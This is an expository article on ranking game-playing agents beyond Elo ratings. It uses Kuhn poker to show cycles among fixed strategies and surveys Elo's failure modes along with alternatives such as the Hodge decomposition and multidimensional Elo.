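# Evaluating learned agents beyond Elo ratings in games with hidden information

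## Hidden cards, learned players and the payoff table

Researchers usually rank game-playing programs by Elo rating, a method from chess that fits one number to each player's record of wins and losses, so that the gap between two numbers predicts who will win. This works when, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In poker, C can sometimes beat A instead, and then no single number per player reproduces the results. Developers rely on such rankings to pick the program they keep at the end of training, and often to choose its opponents during training, so a misleading ranking can harm both choices.

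Chess players see the same board and are uncertain only about future moves. Poker also has hidden information, because each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see. Koller and Pfeffer argue in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that games with hidden information are fundamentally different from games without it, and that the search methods behind chess programs mostly fail on them. A player cannot act differently in two situations that look the same to them, so a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish. In evaluation, an agent is a trained or programmed player whose policy no longer changes. It may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a few lines of code.

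### A poker game with three cards

Full poker is far too large to work through by hand, with 2,598,960 possible five-card hands before anyone bets. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces the game to a deck of three cards, here J, Q and K. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and draws one card, and the third card stays unseen. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins two chips from the other player. If both players check, the higher card wins one chip. If the second player bets after a check, the first player must fold or call. Nobody can raise. The game is zero-sum, so what one player wins the other loses.

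Each seat has six situations to plan for, one for each combination of card and betting so far. Kuhn counted 27 deterministic plans for the first seat and 64 for the second. Most are silly because they involve folding a K or calling a bet with a J. After Kuhn removed these and plans with less obvious mistakes, eight remained for the first seat and four for the second.

Three simple agents are enough to show what goes wrong with rankings. All three bet a K at the first chance, call a bet with a K, fold a J to a bet, and never bet a Q themselves. They differ as follows:

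| Agent | With J, when nobody has bet | With Q, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | checks | folds |
| Bluffer | bets | folds |
| Caller | checks | calls |

None of the three agents ever randomises, so the result of each match-up can be calculated exactly. There are six equally likely deals, and each pair of agents must play all six in both seatings because the two seats are not equally good. The table below gives the first player's result in chips. The deal "J–Q" means the first player holds J and the second holds Q.

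| First seat v. second seat | J–Q | J–K | Q–J | Q–K | K–J | K–Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer v. Tight | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tight v. Bluffer | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Tight v. Caller | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Caller v. Tight | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Caller v. Bluffer | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Bluffer v. Caller | −2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

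Kuhn's paper contains a matrix of the same six-deal sums for every sensible pair of plans, and its six entries for these agents agree with the last column. To get an agent's average per hand, add its result in the first seat to the opponent's first-seat result with the sign reversed, and divide by twelve. For Bluffer against Tight that is (1 + 2)/12. For Tight against Caller it is (1 + 1)/12, and for Caller against Bluffer (0 + 1)/12. Filling in every pair gives the payoff table, the average result of every agent against every other:

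| Chips per hand won by the row agent | v. Tight | v. Bluffer | v. Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0 | −3/12 | +2/12 |
| Bluffer | +3/12 | 0 | −1/12 |
| Caller | −2/12 | +1/12 | 0 |

So Bluffer beats Tight, Tight beats Caller, and Caller beats Bluffer. This cycle means the results are not transitive, since transitivity requires that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C.

Two copies of Tight break even in either seat, so that matchup is the baseline. Replacing one copy with Bluffer changes three of the twelve hands. In two of them, Bluffer bets a J and Tight folds a Q that would have won, a swing of two chips each time. In the third, Bluffer bets a J into a K and loses an extra chip, so its net gain is three. Tight never bluffs, so when Caller calls Tight's bet with a Q, it always loses an extra chip to a K, once in each seat. Against Bluffer, the same calls lose two extra chips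 to a K and win two extra from a J, which cancel out. Caller's profit of one chip comes from the hand where Bluffer bets a J into Caller's K. Tight also wins that chip against Bluffer, but loses four by folding the Q.

Whether the payoff table shows a cycle depends on the unit. If we count hands won instead of chips, Bluffer still beats Tight, eight hands to four, but Tight and Caller split their twelve hands evenly, as do Caller and Bluffer. The cycle disappears because Caller's results against the other two depend on how many chips are won in each hand, not on how often each player wins. The cycle returns in a long match scored by who ends up with more chips.

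### Why fixed habits lose

A best response to an opponent's policy is a policy that earns the most possible against it. A Nash equilibrium, the concept at the centre of Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, is a set of policies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ for that player's equilibrium policy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's. The condition is that, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\sigma_i'$,

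$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^*).$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is also an attractive standard of good play because it guarantees the best possible worst-case result. Koller and Pfeffer stress that the player loses nothing even if the opponent finds out exactly what the policy is.

In Kuhn poker the second player has one equilibrium policy: it bets a J one time in three after a check, and calls a bet with a Q one time in three. Both fractions can be found with a short calculation. For the call, suppose the second player calls with Q with probability *c*, and the first player holds J. Checking loses one chip. Betting meets a K half the time and loses two chips. The other half it meets a Q, and wins one chip if the Q folds or loses two if it calls. The average is −1 + ½(1 − 3*c*), which equals the −1 from checking exactly when *c*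 is 1/3. If the second player calls less often, betting a J beats checking it. Tight and Bluffer both have this weakness, since they have *c* = 0. If the second player calls more often, a sensible opponent stops bluffing and wins chips by betting the K, as Tight does against Caller.

The same reasoning, applied to the other player, gives the bluffing rate. Suppose that after a check the second player always bets a K and bets a J with probability *b*. For a first player who holds a Q and faces a bet, calling is three chips better than folding if the bettor has J and one chip worse if the bettor has K. The two cards are equally likely to be dealt, so calling and folding have the same expected payoff when 3*b* = 1, or *b* = 1/3.

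The first player has a family of equilibrium policies. In each, the player bets a K with some probability γ, which can take any value from 0 to 1, bets a J with probability γ/3, and calls with a Q, after checking, with probability γ/3 + 1/3. All of these policies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because acting first is a disadvantage. When two agents swap seats, the disadvantage cancels out, so the payoff table has zeros on its diagonal.

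No deterministic plan offers this kind of safety. Each of the eight sensible first-seat plans in Kuhn's matrix loses at least one chip over the six deals to some second-seat plan, whereas equilibrium play loses only a third of a chip. Each of the four second-seat plans loses at least one chip to some first-seat plan, whereas equilibrium play wins a third. So every agent that uses fixed plans in both seats loses to some other agent of the same kind. Starting from any such agent, we can find one that beats it, then one that beats that one, and so on. Because there are finitely many plans, the chain must eventually return to an agent already in it, forming a cycle. Tight, Bluffer and Caller are a short example.

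Hidden information is linked to cycles because it removes the guarantee of an optimal deterministic policy. In a game like chess, where nothing is hidden, such a policy exists, even if nobody can write it down. If a pool contains that policy, no other member beats it over both colours, so no cycle can run through the whole pool. With hidden cards, predictable play gives the opponent information, as Koller and Pfeffer put it, and good players have to randomise to withhold it.

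Open games also have cycles, so hidden cards cannot explain all of them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors triples in records from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> policies. Their construction is artificial: each policy uses its early stones to encode which policy it is, identifies its opponent the same way, and then wins or resigns as the desired cycle requires. Their more useful claim is that cycles are plentiful among middling players and become scarce as play approaches the best possible, which gives the spinning top of the title. They sampled roughly a thousand agents for each of several games and found this shape in the games people actually play, although their Go test used a 3×3 board.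 In Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their forces between battlefields, the cycles kept growing with skill instead. Blotto's best play requires mixing over many plans, and on that evidence a poker evaluator cannot count on cycles becoming rarer as the agents improve.

### From a table of agents to a meta-game

The payoff table defines a new, much smaller game. In this meta-game, each player's only move is to choose an agent, and the table gives the payoffs. With Tight, Bluffer and Caller, the meta-game is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of different sizes. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where the choices are versions that rely on different components (random playouts, a network that evaluates positions, a network that proposes moves). The payoffs are their win rates over many full games,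 so the meta-game leaves out the board positions and individual moves.

Writers in this field also use the term "empirical game", and the vocabulary can confuse newcomers. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) reserves "action" and "policy" for the underlying game and uses "strategy" or "style of play" for a choice in the meta-game. Other papers use "agent" and "strategy" interchangeably.

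The meta-game is useful because every tool of game theory applies to it, including best responses and equilibria, but it covers only the agents in the pool, which makes it risky. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, warn that such a game almost always contains only some of the possible strategies. In the three-agent pool, for instance, the best response to Bluffer is Caller, which wins 1/12 of a chip per hand. In the full game of Kuhn poker, the best response bluffs, calls with Q and sometimes checks a K as a trap, and it wins five times as much. Likewise, an equilibrium of the meta-game is a mixture of agents that no agent in the pool can beat, but an agent from outside the pool might beat it easily.

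Filling in the table also takes computation. With two players and interchangeable seats, ten agents make 45 pairings. The number of line-ups grows exponentially with the number of players, since *s* agents in *n* seats give *s* to the power *n* line-ups. Wellman and colleagues describe an auction with three bidders and three bidding rules, where symmetry reduces the 27 line-ups to ten, and they simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. An evaluator can skip the simulations and compute every entry exactly only in small games, as in the Kuhn tables above. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) still uses Kuhn poker, with three players to develop its algorithms and four to test them, and computes every payoff exactly to keep sampling noise out of the comparisons.

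### Two meanings of "incomplete information"

Outside such toy games, the evaluator knows the payoff table only from samples. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses "incomplete information" to mean the evaluator's limited knowledge of this table. The results are noisy, some pairs of agents may never have met, and the data are compatible with several payoff tables that produce different rankings.

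That has nothing to do with hidden cards, but the phrase can be confusing because game theorists already used it in a different sense. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguishes imperfect from incomplete information. Information is imperfect when players cannot see some earlier moves, including chance moves such as the deal. It is incomplete when they do not know the rules themselves, above all one another's payoffs. Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms that do not know each other's costs. Kuhn poker has imperfect but complete information, because a player cannot see the opponent's card but knows the payoff of every outcome.

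Harsanyi also showed how to turn ignorance of a game's payoffs into ignorance of a chance move. Suppose a lottery draws each firm's costs before play begins, and both firms know the odds but see only their own result. The firms now know all the rules of the enlarged game and, like card players after the deal, lack only the full outcome of the draw. This method doesn't help Rowland and colleagues' evaluator, which has to play more games to reduce its uncertainty. Both kinds of ignorance occur in their paper's test on three-player Kuhn poker, because the agents cannot see one another's cards and the researchers' algorithm receives only noisy results.

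A match of 100 hands is too short to show reliably that Caller beats Bluffer. Caller's true edge is 1/12 of a chip per hand, or about 0.083, but single hands swing by one or two chips, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. After 100 hands the standard error of the average is therefore about 0.15, nearly twice the edge, and Caller will be behind in more than a quarter of such matches. An evaluator who saw one of those matches would conclude that Bluffer beats both rivals and that there is no cycle.

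Real tournaments have the same problem. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) reprints results from the 2007 AAAI Computer Poker Competition, in which ten programs competed. Hyperborean beat Tartanian by 0.079 ± 0.148, Tartanian beat SlideRule by 0.503 ± 0.148, and SlideRule beat Hyperborean by 0.048 ± 0.171. Only Tartanian's win over SlideRule is larger than its margin of error, so the apparent Kuhn-like cycle may be due to luck in the cards dealt.

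More hands would settle that question, but not how the programs should be ranked. A fourth program, Bluffbot, beat all nine of its opponents and won 1.577 on average. SlideRule lost to Bluffbot and Tartanian but won so much against the weaker programs that it averaged 7.494. Bluffbot ranks above SlideRule by number of opponents beaten but well below it by average winnings.

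## How Elo ratings work and where they mislead

The poker programs of 2007 ranked in a different order by number of opponents beaten than by average chips won. Elo is closer to the second method because it ranks agents by average score when every pair plays equally often, though the scores are usually wins and losses rather than chips. Most of Elo's failures result from ranking by average score.

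### From results to ratings

Each player *i* has a rating $r_i$, and Elo predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings predict an even match, and a lead of 400 points predicts odds of ten to one. Only the gap matters, so a rating of 1500 means nothing until someone fixes the zero of the scale. After a game the players exchange points. If *S* is player *i*'s score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a draw), the update is

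$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S - \hat p_{ij}),$$

and $r_j$ moves by the same amount in the other direction. The step size *K* is typically 16 or 32. Suppose two players start at 1200 and *K* is 32. The winner of the first game goes to 1216 and the loser to 1184. If the same player wins again, the gain is only 14.5 points, because the ratings already gave that player a 55% chance.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) derives the Elo update as online gradient descent on the logistic loss. For one game, this loss is $-S\log\hat p_{ij}-(1-S)\log(1-\hat p_{ij})$, which grows the more the result contradicts the prediction. Its slope with respect to $r_i$ is a constant times $-(S-\hat p_{ij})$, so the update moves both ratings a small step in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

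Ratings computed this way keep jittering with every game. An evaluator who has all the results can instead search for the ratings with the smallest total loss, which amounts to fitting a statistical model known as Bradley–Terry. Both procedures aim at the same point. Write $p_{ij}$ for the true probability that *i* beats *j*, and let every pair play equally often. The slopes cancel when, for every player *i*,

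$$\sum_j p_{ij} = \sum_j \hat p_{ij}.$$

For each player, the total wins that the ratings predict across all opponents must equal the player's actual wins. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that ratings meeting this condition exist and are unique as long as a chain of games connects every player to every other.

The condition constrains only the players' total scores, so Elo gives the same ratings to the many different tables of results that share those totals. The condition also implies that a higher total always means a higher rating, because adding to both sides the half point that a player would average against itself makes the right-hand side the same increasing function of the rating for everyone. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) uses essentially this argument to prove that Elo ranks players by average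 win rate when matchmaking is uniform.

Glicko and TrueSkill, two well-known successors, add a second number per player for how uncertain the rating is. A newcomer's rating then moves a lot after each game, and a veteran's hardly at all. Uncertainty also pulls the predictions towards an even match. Glicko multiplies the rating gap by

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3\alpha^2(v_i^2+v_j^2)/\pi^2}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 10}{400},$$

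where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the two players' rating deviations. For a gap of 200 points Elo predicts a 76% chance for the stronger player. If both players have a deviation of 350, Glicko predicts 65%. TrueSkill works similarly but replaces the logistic curve with that of the normal distribution. In both systems a player's strength is still a single number, so neither can represent a cycle.

### Cycles

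In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to one. Each therefore scores a total of 1 against the other two, so all three have the same Elo rating. Elo predicts an even game between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

Real programs can form milder cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues examined three of the eight Go programs in a set of published results. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its position-evaluating network beat a version that relied on its move-proposing network 70% of the time. The move-proposing version beat a rival program, Zen, every time, but Zen beat the position-evaluating version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

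Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, looked for cycles among learned agents in Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands. Fifty agents played 500 games per pair, and 15% of the trios among the top twenty formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is weak evidence of real cycles, because three equally good agents would form one 25% of the time by chance. It is more convincing that the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error in 26 of the 190 pairs among the top twenty, since chance would produce only about five such upsets if every pair were even.

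### Hands won and chips won

Tight, Bluffer and Caller form a cycle when scored by chips but not by hands won. Bluffer beats Tight in two-thirds of hands, and the other two pairings are even. Adding each strategy's win rates against the other two gives 7/6 for Bluffer, 1 for Caller and 5/6 for Tight. The Elo ratings that reproduce these totals put Bluffer 39 points above Caller and Caller 39 points above Tight. These gaps predict that Bluffer wins 61% of hands against Tight and 56% against Caller, which add up to the same 1.17 as the true 67% and 50%. Elo therefore ranks Bluffer above Caller, although Caller wins a twelfth of a chip per hand from Bluffer on average.

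An evaluator could play longer matches instead and award each one to whoever finishes with more chips. The following ratings, centred on zero, come from the fixed-point condition, with a normal approximation for the longer matches:

| Hands per match | Tight | Bluffer | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39 | +39 | 0 |
| 100 | −18 | +66 | −49 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When matches last 100 hands, Tight and Caller swap places in the ratings, although no agent has changed its policy. Tight now wins about 92% of its matches against Caller because of an edge that doesn't show up in hands won. At 10,000 hands, the better agent in each pair almost always wins. Each agent then beats one opponent and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, so all three have the same rating.

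An evaluator can also compute Elo directly from chips by rescaling them so that losing two chips scores 0 and winning two scores 1. By the argument above, Elo then ranks agents by mean winnings, which puts Bluffer about 14 points ahead of the other two, which tie. This removes the dependence on match length but still ranks Bluffer above an agent that beats it.

### Clones

An average over opponents also depends on which opponents are there. The next table gives each agent's mean winnings in chips per 100 hands, over all the other members of the pool:

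| Pool | Tight | Bluffer | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | −4.2 | **+8.3** | −4.2 |
| Four Callers, one Tight, one Bluffer | **+8.3** | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Five Bluffers, one Tight, one Caller | −18.1 | +2.8 | **+4.2** |

Any of the three can come first, depending on how many copies of each are in the pool. Tight's rating rises with extra Callers because it beats Caller, and Caller's rises with extra Bluffers for the same reason. When matches are very long, a single duplicate is enough to determine which agent ranks first. With two Callers in the pool, Elo rates Tight 183 points above Bluffer and so predicts that Tight wins 74% of their matches, but Bluffer wins them all.

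Adding copies of an agent to the pool distorts Elo predictions even without a cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one B in the pool, the fitted ratings give A a 78% chance against C, which is already too low. With ten copies of B, Lanctot and colleagues found that the prediction drops to 63%, because most of A's and C's games are then against B, and the two do almost equally well in those games.

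Copies can end up in a pool without anyone adding them on purpose, because a training run saves checkpoints as it goes and these often play alike. Nine of the twenty agents in Ananda Kumar's final round robin were checkpoints of one run. Clones can also hurt methods other than Elo. When *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) cloned eight agents to make a pool of sixteen, ranking errors among the original eight generally rose across the algorithms it compared.

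Other changes to the pool also move the ratings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo of unchanged agents could vary significantly when the set of evaluated agents changed, and therefore treats Elo only as supplementary information. The pool may also be unlike the opponents that matter. Three of Ananda Kumar's agents, trained more heavily against fixed outside opponents, finished 16th, 17th and 20th of twenty by number of opponents beaten, yet they beat two language models from outside the pool more often than any other finalist did.

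### Results that do not add up

Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when their results are perfectly transitive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, construct a family of three-player examples in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. When both probabilities are above one half, the correct order is 1, 2, 3. But if γ is 0.55 and δ is 0.95, player 1's win probabilities add up to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, while player 2's add up to 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo therefore puts player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 2 wins 61% of their games, although player 2 actually wins 45%.

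What fails is a stronger property than transitivity. Elo's ratings are differences on a scale, so the gap from 1 to 3 must equal the gap from 1 to 2 plus the gap from 2 to 3. Balduzzi and colleagues give a condition on trios that decides whether any set of Elo ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities. If each pair in a trio plays one game, a circle of wins must be as likely in one direction as in the other:

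$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}.$$

Under the Elo model, player 1 would have to beat player 3 about 96% of the time instead of 55%. Player 1 wins slightly more than half its games against everyone, while player 2 beats weak opponents more often. Both types are familiar in poker, and the second gets a higher Elo rating.

The same thing happened among the Exploding Kittens agents. The agent rated first of fifty won 58.5% of its games, more than any other agent, but ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it lost to eleven of them. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. Some of the 26 upsets among the top twenty may therefore come from lopsided margins rather than cycles.

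Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, propose a fix. They write each result as $P_{ij} = 2p_{ij}-1$, which is positive when *i* beats *j*, and replace it with $\tanh(\beta P_{ij})/\beta$ before fitting Elo. They prove that for a large enough β the ratings keep the order of any transitive game without ties. With β that large, a narrow win counts almost as much as a lopsided one, so in the example player 1 gets credit for two wins, player 2 for one and player 3 for none. This makes the method sensitive to noise when the evaluator has few games, because a result measured at 51% may really be 49%, and the method treats the two as opposites. Vadori and Savani also show that the disc rating, the two-number alternative that Bertrand and colleagues propose, can get the order of a transitive game wrong.

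When results do not add up, the ratings also depend on the schedule. Hamilton and colleagues prove that at least two schedules then always give different final ratings, however many games the players complete. Their proof uses schedules in which exactly one chain of games connects any two players. Single hands of Kuhn poker are an example. If Tight plays both Caller and Bluffer, but those two never meet, Tight and Caller get equal ratings and Bluffer is rated 120 points higher. If Bluffer plays the other two and they never meet, Bluffer and Caller are equal and Tight is 120 points lower. If only Caller plays both of the others, all three are equal.

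A skewed schedule can even make Elo rank a weaker player above a stronger one. In a five-player example from Tang and colleagues, player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everybody else. But player 3 meets only the weakest player, while player 2 has to play the strongest, and Elo rates player 3 more than 600 points higher. Training systems skew their schedules deliberately to give the learner opponents it can learn from. Ananda Kumar's training league favoured opponents that the learner beat about half the time, and the ratings it computed during training did not match the order of the later tournament, where every pair played equally often. Each run's ratings also came from its own pool, so the schedule and the pool may both have contributed to the mismatch.

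### Unequal seats, many players and games without a loser

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that Elo applies only to symmetric two-player zero-sum games. Swapping seats and averaging the results makes Kuhn poker symmetric, but this doesn't work if an agent can play only one role. In a game of attackers against defenders, an attacker never plays another attacker, and the difference between an attacker's rating and a defender's reflects both skill and any advantage the rules give one side.

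In a three-player game, the chance that *i* beats *j* depends on who the third player is. Evaluators get around this by splitting each game into pairwise results, which discards that information. For games between teams of equal size, *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension called decomposed Elo, which rates both the team and its members but, like standard Elo, needs transitive results. In a general-sum game such as a negotiation, both sides may do well, so there is no loser to take points from. Even a comparison between two models can involve a third player. People who vote on chatbot answers in the Chatbot Arena also choose the prompts, and Marris, Liu and colleagues argue that this is naturally modeled as a three-player game between two models and a prompt. The two-player Elo ranking can miss a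 model that excels on one kind of prompt.

### When one number is enough

Elo is hard to beat when games are scarce. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the card game Hearthstone, and rejected it on all eight. They then predicted each game from earlier ones using three single-number ratings (Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill), a version of Elo that gives each player a vector and can represent cycles, and a record of each pair's win rate. One of the single-number ratings had the lowest loss in seven of the eight datasets.

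Their explanation splits a method's loss into two parts: how badly even its best possible parameters fit the data, and the extra loss from having to learn those parameters as the games come in. Elo has one parameter per player, and its average learning loss shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{N/T}$ for *N* players and *T* games. The plain record needs one parameter per pair of players, or $N(N-1)/2$. Below roughly a thousand games per player, the learning loss dominates and the simple model tends to predict better. In the six datasets of human players, the average player had between 39 and 201 games. Hearthstone had 27 types of deck and about 4,600 games for each, and there the vector version predicted best. But even with more than 23,000 votes per chatbot, the vector version did no better than Elo, because its best fit was barely closer to the data.

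Developers of learned agents rarely have so few games that scarcity favours Elo. Each of Ananda Kumar's twenty finalists played 38,000. Elo can still be justified when a pool's results are nearly additive, so that A's advantage over B and B's over C together predict A's advantage over C. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had such a case when measuring how the strength of AlphaZero-style agents grows with computing power in Hex, a board game with no hidden information. The agents came from one family and differed mainly in size and length of training, and every pair played 1,024 matches. Jones also had a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9 and set its rating to zero, so the ratings measured distance from perfect play as well as rank within the pool. Jones noted that Elo assumes transitivity and judged that the extra complexity of Glicko or TrueSkill would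 not improve the analysis.

An evaluator can also check whether the choice of rating method changes the ranking. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked language models at Werewolf, a party game with secret roles, and found that Elo, two voting methods and a game-theoretic rating agreed. The full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two each, which suggests that the cycles in the samples were noise.

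Training pipelines keep using Elo partly out of habit and partly because it takes little computation. An update needs two ratings and one result, so it can run after every training game, and it produces a single curve that should go up. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses Elo because it is simple, familiar and easy to interpret, but also lists the usual objections and adds two analyses in response. Relying on Elo is riskier when the rating controls the training. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that in population-based training, which uses agents' performance to tune the settings of a whole population, an agent can gain rating merely because the population fills up with opponents it beats.

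Developers also commonly keep the checkpoint with the highest rating. In the Exploding Kittens tournament, developers following that rule would have picked an agent that lost to eleven of its nineteen opponents in the next round, while the agent rated second lost to none.

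## Separating a ranking from the cycles in the same results

In one payoff table, Bluffer wins more chips on average than Tight or Caller but loses to Caller. An Elo rating captures only the average. The Hodge decomposition splits such a table into two tables, one that a single number per agent explains completely and one that holds everything else. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method, which came from earlier work on statistical ranking, to the evaluation of agents.

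### The Hodge decomposition

The method needs an antisymmetric table, in which *j*'s result against *i* is minus *i*'s result against *j*. Zero-sum payoffs averaged over both seats have this form. Win probabilities don't, but their log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, do. Write $A_{ij}$ for the entry and *n* for the number of agents. Each agent's rating is the average of its row, counting the zero against itself:

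$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}.$$

The transitive part of each entry is $r_i - r_j$, and the cyclic part is the remainder. The remainder also has a formula of its own:

$$A_{ij} - (r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left(A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki}\right).$$

Each bracket adds up the results around a loop from *i* to *j* to *k* and back to *i*. If ratings fully explain the results, every loop adds up to zero because the rating differences cancel. When the results are expressed as log-odds, this is the same condition on trios that determines whether Elo can fit a set of win probabilities.

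In twelfths of a chip, Bluffer's row averages 2/3, and the rows of Tight and Caller average −1/3 each. The split is then:

| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer v. Tight | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Tight v. Caller | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Caller v. Bluffer | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Bluffer is 1 better than each of the other two agents. On top of that, the three agents form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each beats one opponent by 2 and loses to the other by 2. These two parts are orthogonal, since multiplying their values for each pairing and adding the products gives 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. The sum of squares for the results is therefore the total for the two parts, 2 + 12 = 14. The cyclic part, which the ratings leave out, accounts for 12/14 of the squared variation, or 86%.

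The word "cyclic" can mislead, however. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) points out that results with a cyclic part can still be transitive, and that a real cycle appears when that part dominates the rest. Kuhn poker scored by hands won has no cycle, yet a third of its squared log-odds falls in the cyclic part. The ratings favour Bluffer over Caller and Caller over Tight, but the cyclic part cancels both advantages exactly, so those pairings are even. The transitive trio that Elo put in the wrong order, with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, also has a third of its variation in the cyclic part. This part measures how far results depart from additivity, and a cycle is the most extreme departure.

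The split also depends on the pool, because the ratings are averages over it. If a second Caller joins, Tight and Bluffer have equal ratings, and the cyclic share rises from 86% to 95%. If the fourth agent instead plays Kuhn's equilibrium policy in both seats, it breaks even against the other three, because none of them makes the kind of mistake that loses to equilibrium play. Its rating is therefore zero, and Bluffer still ranks first, even though no agent can beat the equilibrium policy on average.

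### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues use the decomposition to extend Elo. A first idea might be to score each agent on several skills and add the scores up with fixed weights. But the weighted sum is again one number per agent, so the model is still Elo. The effect of a skill has to depend on the opponent. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, therefore keeps the rating $r_i$ and gives each agent two further numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$:

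$$\hat p_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The new term changes sign when *i* and *j* swap places, so the two win probabilities still add up to one. If we plot each agent as the point $(a_i, b_i)$, the term is the signed area of the parallelogram whose sides run from the origin to the two agents' points. Three points evenly spaced on a circle around the origin give the same signed area for each consecutive pair, which makes a pure cycle like the one in the Kuhn table.

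A larger pool may need more than one such pair of numbers per agent. The Schur decomposition writes any antisymmetric *n* × *n* table as a sum of at most *n*/2 patterns, each produced by one pair per agent and scaled by its own strength. An evaluator keeps the strongest few.

The model learns from single games much as Elo does. Let *e* be the difference between the score and the prediction for player *i*. Gradient descent adds a multiple of *e* to $r_i$ and subtracts it from $r_j$, and it also changes player *i*'s pair by

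$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + e\,b_j, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i - e\,a_j,$$

with the corresponding changes for player *j*. Balduzzi and colleagues' code moves the ratings with a step sixteen times larger. If all the pairs start at zero, they stay there, so the evaluator has to start them somewhere else.

Their test used the same eight Go programs whose results Elo had misjudged: seven variants of AlphaGo, and Zen. They measured the error as the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. It was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo with one pair of numbers. The difference is easy to see among the three programs that form a cycle:

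| Pairing | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) beats AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Unlike Elo, mElo picks the right favourite in all 28 pairings of the eight programs, but this is weak evidence of predictive power. The model fits those pairings with 24 parameters, although not all of them can vary independently. A model that flexible should match the table closely, and Balduzzi and colleagues report no test on pairings left out of the fit.

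### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues represent each agent *i* by a point $(u_i, v_i)$ in a plane, with no separate rating. In their disc game, *i* beats *j* with probability $\sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$. If every $v_i$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\sigma(u_i - u_j)$, which is Elo, so a disc can represent an ordinary ranking as well as a cycle.

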